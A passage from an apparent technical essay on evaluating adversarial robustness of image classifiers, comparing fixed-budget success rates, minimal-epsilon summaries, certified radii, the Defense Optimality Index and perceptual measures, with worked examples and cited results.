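|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the defence | 30% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Success rate after the defence | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
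| Improvement in percentage points | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The defence is the same in every column, but a researcher who chooses the budget after seeing the curve can report a 20-point improvement or none.

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) compare a new attack with six earlier ones on three models, using 100 images for each setting. They report choosing l∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.005 (about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255) by grid search. At the lower end, the models' answers stay close to the original under all the attacks, while the differences between attacks "become pronounced" at the upper end.

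On Qwen2.5-VL, the new attack reduced word overlap with the original answer by 30.5% to 97.9% more than the strongest earlier attack did, depending on the budget. On Gemma 3, its largest advantage was 3.1%.

It is reasonable to avoid budgets at which every attack fails or every attack succeeds. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues test several budgets and explain how they chose them, which makes their comparison much more useful than one at a single unexplained budget. But they only test budgets where the differences are large, so the results don't show whether the earlier attacks do as well at 2/255 or 8/255. The reported advantages are therefore poor estimates of the advantage outside the tested range.

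### Does anything single out 8/255?

Liang and colleagues could find no rigorous argument for the budgets RobustBench uses. The justification is that changes this small should leave an image's true label intact, but they object that this reasoning supports other budgets too.

Measurements by Risse and colleagues support the objection. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest l∞ distance between two images of different classes was 0.27. The image halfway between those two is within 0.135 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels, so no classifier can be robust on both images at a budget of 0.135 (about 34/255) or more. The standard budget of 8/255 is less than a quarter of that limit, so the limit gives no reason to prefer it to 4/255 or 12/255. People might find some altered images ambiguous at budgets well below 34/255, which would lower the limit but still wouldn't determine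 which budget to use.

The limit also varies between datasets. For traffic signs, the smallest distance between classes was 0.07, and half of that is about 9/255. A budget of 8/255 is thus close to the point where robustness on every image becomes impossible. For MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.88, and half of that is 0.44, which is well above the common budget of 0.3. Risse and colleagues therefore recommend choosing budgets to suit the data.

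Liang and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy at a preset budget is often a bad measure and that evaluators should find each image's minimal epsilon instead. Their third reason, after the arbitrary budget and the crossing curves, is that many different perturbations succeed when the budget is well above an image's minimal epsilon, and different attacks tend to find different kinds. The minimal epsilon is the same however many perturbations achieve it.

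This third reason is weaker than the other two. A fixed-budget test needs only one successful perturbation, so having many is not a problem in itself. In practice, the minimum found also depends on the attack. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, Liang and colleagues found a median l1 distance of 10.5 with FAB and 7.3 with their own solver.

### The case for a fixed budget

If the evaluator knows the attacker's limit, the success rate at that limit is the right quantity to measure. Suppose a system must withstand changes of up to 4/255. A model that fails on 20% of inputs at 4/255 is a worse choice than one that fails on 10%, even if the first model does better at 12/255. Performance at other budgets doesn't affect this decision, and averaging over all budgets could lead to the wrong choice.

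A fixed budget is also a fair test of models trained for that limit. Croce and colleagues match each RobustBench leaderboard to the type of attack its models were trained to resist. Their list of an earlier benchmark's flaws includes testing models against other types of attack and using excessively large perturbations. A developer who trained a network for 8/255 may have accepted poor results at 16/255 to get better ones at 8/255.

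#### Cost

A fixed-budget attack can stop once it finds a successful perturbation, but a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching for a smaller one. AutoAttack's query counts in the tests by Scionis and colleagues imply that it used nearly 10,000 queries for each image that survived at 8/255 and fewer than 200 for each one that didn't.

Across the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, AutoAttack averaged about 5,100 queries per image at the reference l∞ budgets. Their largest minimum-norm ensemble always uses 12,000. Their smallest uses 4,000, fewer than AutoAttack's average, and left robust accuracy only 0.3 percentage points higher on average than AutoAttack did.

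#### Strength at the reference budget

Concentrating on one budget can also make the attack slightly stronger there. On the same 13 networks, the 12,000-query ensemble compares with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | Reference budget, CIFAR-10 | Reference budget, ImageNet | Stronger on average | Networks where the ensemble was at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 12 | 40 | Ensemble, by 0.6 points | 10 of 13 |
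| l2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Ensemble, by 1.5 points | 13 of 13 |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 | AutoAttack, by 0.2 points | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack's advantage under l∞ is small, at most 0.9 points on any network. The comparison favours AutoAttack somewhat, because Scionis and colleagues chose the competing ensemble for its performance over whole curves. Still, most leaderboard entries are for l∞, and an evaluator who needs only the figure at 8/255 has no reason to switch from AutoAttack.

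#### A common leaderboard

With one agreed budget, researchers can compare results across papers and years. The robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% at present. Researchers can also correct an entry by showing that a better attack succeeds on more images within the same budget. RobustBench invites such submissions and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has established for each model.

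This affects the ranking of the most robust models. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score and puts MeanSparse, a modified version of a large robust network, first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list it second with 73.10%, presumably because another attack succeeded where AutoAttack had failed. That 2.18-point difference is more than three times the gap between the first and second entries in their list.

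The standard test, AutoAttack, works because RobustBench restricts the models it accepts. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, whose predictions are randomised, or which run an optimisation loop for each input. AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of such models, so excluding them makes comparisons more reliable but leaves some defences off the leaderboard.

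In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 defended models on the four leaderboards for l∞ and l2 attacks. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes:

| Leaderboard | Budget | Defended models | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% |

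None of these averages is near 0% or 100%, so the standard budgets can still distinguish between defended models. But the leaderboards have changed little recently. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a 2024 network by Bartoldson in first place. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's code had not changed for five months as of the end of August 2025.

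## What does the smallest successful budget hide?

Once an evaluator knows every image's minimal epsilon, the whole robustness curve follows. Most papers then reduce the list to a single number, and very different lists can share that number. Suppose the minimal values for ten images, in units of 1/255, are

- 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 30 and 40 on Model C;
- 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 on Model D.

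| Summary | Model C | Model D | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (in 1/255) | 11.0 | 6.7 | C |
| Median (in 1/255) | 6.5 | 6.5 | tie |
| 20% quantile (in 1/255) | 1 | 5 | D |
| Success rate at 4/255 | 30% | 0% | D |
| Success rate at 8/255 | 60% | 90% | C |

The 20% quantile is the budget at which an ideal attack succeeds on a fifth of the images.

### What each summary depends on

An extra 1/255 adds the same amount to the mean whichever image it comes from. Raising Model C's largest value from 40 to 50 would add 1.0 to its mean, and so would raising its three values of 1 to 4.33 each, but only the second change would help against an attacker limited to 4/255. Two images account for 7.0 of Model C's mean of 11.0.

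The median depends only on the middle of the list. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) recommends it because outliers barely affect it and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a budget. But the median would stay at 6.5/255 even if Model C misclassified its four most fragile images without any attack.

A low quantile describes only the most fragile images. It can also be zero because the network gets some images wrong before any attack. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies about 6% of clean images, so its 5% quantile is zero unless the evaluator excludes those images first.

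The area under the robust-accuracy curve equals the mean smallest successful budget if the curve extends to the budget where accuracy reaches zero. If the evaluator stops earlier, the area equals the mean after every value above the stopping point is replaced by the stopping point. Model D has the larger area when the curve stops at 8/255 (6.6 against 5.4), but Model C has the larger area when it stops at 16/255 (7.2 against 6.7). The areas are equal at 13.5/255.

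### Images that the attack never fooled

The comparison also depends on the stopping point when a search ends at a ceiling and leaves some examples censored, with no successful perturbation found. With a ceiling of 16/255, Model C has two censored images and Model D has none. If the evaluator drops the censored images, Model C's mean falls to 5.0/255 and Model D appears more robust. Counting them as 16/255 raises Model C's mean to 7.2/255 and puts it ahead again. With a ceiling of 12/255, however, the same method gives Model C a mean of 6.4/255 and puts it behind. Replacing censored values with the ceiling is fine if the evaluator reports the result as the area under the robust accuracy curve up to that ceiling, but misleading if the result is presented as an estimate of the full mean.

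Leaving failures out of the mean distance also makes weak attacks look strong. For the hardest target classes on MNIST, the loss function that Carlini and Wagner adopted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every image, with a mean l2 distance of 6.03. A loss function they rejected succeeded on only 18% of the images but had a lower mean distance, 2.93.

When Croce and Hein introduced FAB, they too averaged each attack's distances over only the images on which it succeeded, so two attacks' averages could cover different sets of images. They also reported each model's robust accuracy at five budgets, which avoids this problem because it is calculated over every image.

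To compute the median smallest budget, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* assigns zero to images the model already misclassifies and infinity to images on which the attack fails. The median is therefore infinite if the attack fails on more than half of the images, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes. The top RobustBench network still classifies about 74% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, so a search that stops at that budget shows only that the network's median is above 8/255.

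### Can easy images raise the average?

#### Certified averages

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the mean certified radius to compare smoothed classifiers. Let p be the probability that the base network gives the correct label under the random noise. With 1 − p as the bound for the second most common label, the earlier formula for the radius reduces to

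r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) if p is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

Their theoretical objection starts from a classifier that gives every image the same label. Noise never changes its answer, so p is 1 for every image it gets right, and only the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier for which p is 0.9 on every image, using two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence:

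| Noisy copies per image | Mean radius, constant classifier | Mean radius, p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier has the larger mean radius, although it is wrong on half of the images. With enough copies, its mean radius can exceed any given number.

They also show that the radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. At the extreme, the same small increase in p can add over 1,000 times as much radius on an easy image as on a hard one.

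Training methods seem to have exploited this. Sun and colleagues compared networks trained simply on noisy images with networks trained by CAT-RS, which had the highest mean radius of the earlier methods they tested on CIFAR-10. They then built a method of their own that concentrates on easy images. After a warm-up period, it discards training images with low p, samples the others more often the larger their radius, and searches for noise that still fools the network. With σ = 0.5, the results were:

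| Training | Mean radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method that neglects hard images has the highest mean radius and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. It does improve accuracy at large radii, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they object that the mean hides the lost accuracy. Of the 13 conference papers they reviewed, seven claimed the best results to date based on the mean radius, without improving accuracy at every radius.

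#### Attack-based averages

The argument about steepness doesn't apply to distances found by attacks. The factor of 1,000 comes from converting a probability into a radius, whereas an attack measures the distance directly. Easy images can still dominate an attack-based mean, but less strongly. A defence that lengthens every distance by 10% adds 4/255 for an image at 40/255 and only 0.1/255 for an image at 1/255.

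The constant classifier remains a problem for the mean. On CIFAR-10 it is correct on one image in ten, and no perturbation changes its answer on those images. Its mean is therefore a tenth of whatever ceiling the evaluator chooses. With a ceiling of 8/255 the mean is a harmless 0.8/255, but with the whole pixel range as the ceiling it is 25.5/255, more than twice Model C's mean. The median is zero in both cases.

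Nobody would deploy such a model, but a real network could be very stable on a few classes and fragile on the others. A low ceiling limits how much the stable classes can raise the mean.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a way to rank models without choosing a reference budget. For each image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in a pool achieves. The robustness curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary model as robust on each image as the best real one. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

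DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, so they equal mean minimal distances. The DOI is therefore the model's mean divided by the frontier's, and within one pool, ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by their means.

If the lists for Models C and D cover the same images in the same order, the frontier is 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 30 and 40, with a mean of 12.3. Model C scores 89% and Model D 54%. A third model, Model E, misclassifies the first nine images without any attack but withstands any perturbation below 120/255 on the tenth. Adding it raises the frontier's mean to 20.3 and lowers the scores of Models C and D to 54% and 33%. Model E scores highest, at 59%, although it classifies only one image correctly.

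Adding a model can't change the order of the others, but it can change all their scores. Scores from different pools are therefore not comparable, so Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool. The frontier is also sensitive to attack failures, because taking the largest distance for each image tends to select the cases where the attack most overestimated the smallest successful perturbation. The published pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. Such a defence could get an undeservedly high score and lower the other models' scores.

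#### One score and one budget can disagree

Among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal's has the highest l∞ score at 87.7%, followed by Cui's at 83.8%. At 8/255, AutoAttack leaves Gowal's network with a robust accuracy of 66.5% and Cui's with 67.8%. Gowal's network has a mean distance almost 5% larger but fails on more images at the standard budget. This is possible only if the two networks' curves cross, and the score doesn't show where. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the area under the curve and advise choosing between two models by the part of the curve that matters for the application.

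The rankings hardly depend on how many queries the attacks use. The order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

#### Rankings by norm

The DOI removes the choice of budget but not the choice of norm. These are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Norm used in training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
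| Gowal | l∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang | l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Zhong (TRADES) | l0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Each network trained for a single norm ranks first in that norm. Maini's network, trained for three norms including l∞, ranks first in none of them and only 15th in l∞.

The order is much more stable on ImageNet, where all ten networks had l∞ training. Three networks by Singh are among the top four in every norm. The large changes on CIFAR-10 probably come mainly from the variety of norms used to train the networks there.

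The four scores can be averaged because each is a ratio without units, but the right weights depend on what an attacker can do to the input. Equal weights, which treat the four kinds of attack as equally important, would put Jiang's network first with 65.6%, ahead of Gowal's with 50.9%.

### Examples that barely succeed

An image at exactly its minimal epsilon lies on the boundary between two labels, so the model gives the wrong label with almost no lead over the correct one. The full version of Carlini and Wagner's loss has a setting for this, the confidence margin κ (kappa):

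f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

The loss keeps falling until the target class t's score exceeds the next-highest score by κ. They set κ = 0 in their main experiments, so the loss stopped falling once t had the highest score.

The linear classifier from earlier has a margin of 0.6 and a minimal l∞ distance of 7.65/255. If the attacker wants the wrong label to lead by 0.6, the perturbation has to change the score by 1.2, which doubles the distance to 15.3/255.

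#### Rounding and compression

An image changed only just enough to fool a model lies close to the decision boundary, so any later change can push it back across. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to whole pixel levels rarely mattered for the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, but they couldn't ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations. When rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

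Compression is harder for the attacker to handle than rounding. Saving a picture as a JPEG usually changes many pixel values by more than rounding does, and the attacker may not know the compression settings. A perturbation that barely succeeds on the original pixels is therefore likely to fail in some of the compressed files.

#### Other models

Minimal examples also tend to fail on models other than the one used to make them. In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) ran six minimum-norm attacks, including FAB and FMN, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network under l∞. All six succeeded on 100% of the images, but the same altered images succeeded between 0% and 5.6% of the time on four defended networks.

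HORNET searches for the smallest budget at which an adversarial example transfers from one network, the source, to another, the target. It uses the usual coarse sweep and binary refinement, but runs PGD on the source and tests the result on the target. With up to 20 tests on the target for each image, it succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of the images across the same four networks.

That comparison shows that an attacker without access to the target's gradients can often succeed by using a larger budget and a few queries. It doesn't show that PGD transfers better at an equal perturbation size, because HORNET could enlarge the perturbation until it worked, while the minimum-norm attacks had one attempt each at a size chosen for another model.

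The required budget also depends on which source networks the attack uses. HORNET attacked a network designed to remove perturbations before classifying, and succeeded on 53.5% of the images with one source network and 98.6% with several.

A minimal epsilon found with full access therefore applies to an attacker who knows the model and controls the exact pixels it receives. It still fairly measures how close the decision boundary is, but it understates the budget needed by an attacker with less knowledge or control. To measure that budget, the evaluator can make the success test stricter, for example by requiring the wrong class to lead by a set margin or by testing each image after compression.

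A fixed-budget attack often produces sturdier adversarial examples, because it can use any remaining budget to increase the loss after the label has changed. The success rate doesn't measure this either, since a barely misclassified example and a confidently misclassified one each count as one success.

### What the norm leaves out

#### Image size

For the same change per value, l2 distance grows with the number of pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 12.2 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528. The usual l2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over the picture, they allow changes of about 2.3/255 and 2.0/255 per value, so the ImageNet budget allows slightly less change per value even though it is six times as large.

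The same problem affects l0. To reach a random target class, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST (2.0% of the image) and 410 on ImageNet (less than 0.5%).

Some measures correct for size. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes one that divides the l2 distance by the square root of the number of altered pixels. This gives the typical change per altered pixel, but changing one pixel gets the same value as changing every pixel by that amount.

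#### Visibility

Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in how easily people notice them. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, altered photographs so that vision-language models no longer reported a chosen object. The noise was easier to see in flat regions, such as a clear sky, than in textured ones.

They then compared different l∞ limits, using two automatic measures of how similar the altered picture looks to the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares features computed by a neural network and is 0 for identical pictures. On the model BLIP-2, the results were:

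| l∞ limit | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| none | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |

The attack without a limit hid the object more often than the one limited to 51/255, and its pictures were more similar to the originals by both measures. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that each region of a picture has its own suitable budget, which a single limit can't account for. A few large changes in textured areas produce a large l∞ norm but may be hard to see. On a second model, Instruct-BLIP, the unlimited attack again preserved the picture better than the one limited to 51/255 but hid the object slightly less often.

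#### When the picture itself changes

A large minimal epsilon is good only if the altered picture still shows the same thing. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives examples for l∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. It describes the changes at 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some pictures look partly altered, such as a frog that begins to resemble a deer. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often change the label a person would give.

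Tramèr and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of error. A model can change its answer when a person would not, or keep its answer when a person would change theirs. A model that resists very large perturbations may be making the second kind of error, which is counted as robustness when we measure by minimal epsilon. Almost two thirds of Model C's mean comes from values of 30/255 and 40/255, where this is a serious possibility.

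Whether a changed picture still looks like its original class depends on more than the size of the change. At large budgets, attacks that follow the gradients of a robust network tend to produce pictures that look like another class. Attacks on an ordinary network, or attacks that search at random, can leave the picture recognisable at the same budget. Addepalli and colleagues therefore use gradient-free attacks to measure robustness at 16/255. The contrast of the original picture also matters, so a single maximum budget can be too high for some pictures and too low for others.

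Training at large budgets can reduce accuracy for the same reason, since the network learns to label the deer-like picture a frog. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget of standard PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, while robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, the larger training budget lowered robust accuracy even at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. Conflicting labels are one explanation for these drops. Another is that the larger budget made training harder.

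### Curves, caps and perceptual measures

Publishing the whole curve avoids the problems of single summaries and takes no extra computation once the minimal values are known. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, reports the success rate, the median minimal distance and the curve of success rate against budget. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set for smoothed classifiers. They would call one model better across certification settings only if it is ahead at every value of p from 0.5 to 1. The curves of Model C and Model D cross, so by the same standard neither is better, which is accurate but doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

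Capping the range makes a ranking possible again and prevents very large values from dominating. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* describes a measure that gives the share of the range of plausible alterations over which accuracy stays above a required level. With a plausible range of 16/255 and a required accuracy of 75%, Model C scores 6% and Model D 38%. With a required accuracy of 35%, Model C scores 56% and Model D 44%.

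A cap should lie below the point where perturbations change what people see. For CIFAR-10, the examples from Addepalli and colleagues suggest a value between 8/255 and 16/255. Models C and D change places within that range, so two defensible caps can rank them differently. Reporting the area with the cap set at each end of the range would show this.

Adding a perceptual measure such as LPIPS can help identify altered pictures whose original label is no longer correct, but how well this works depends on the network that computes the features. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with its standard network failed to separate perturbations that change the label a person would give from those that don't, while LPIPS with an adversarially trained network separated them well. They also note that finding a measure that matches human perception is as hard as building a network that gives the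 same answers as people.

People can do some of this checking by labeling the perturbed images. An evaluator with limited time should start with the images that needed the largest perturbations, because they contribute most to the mean budget and are the most likely to have changed meaning.
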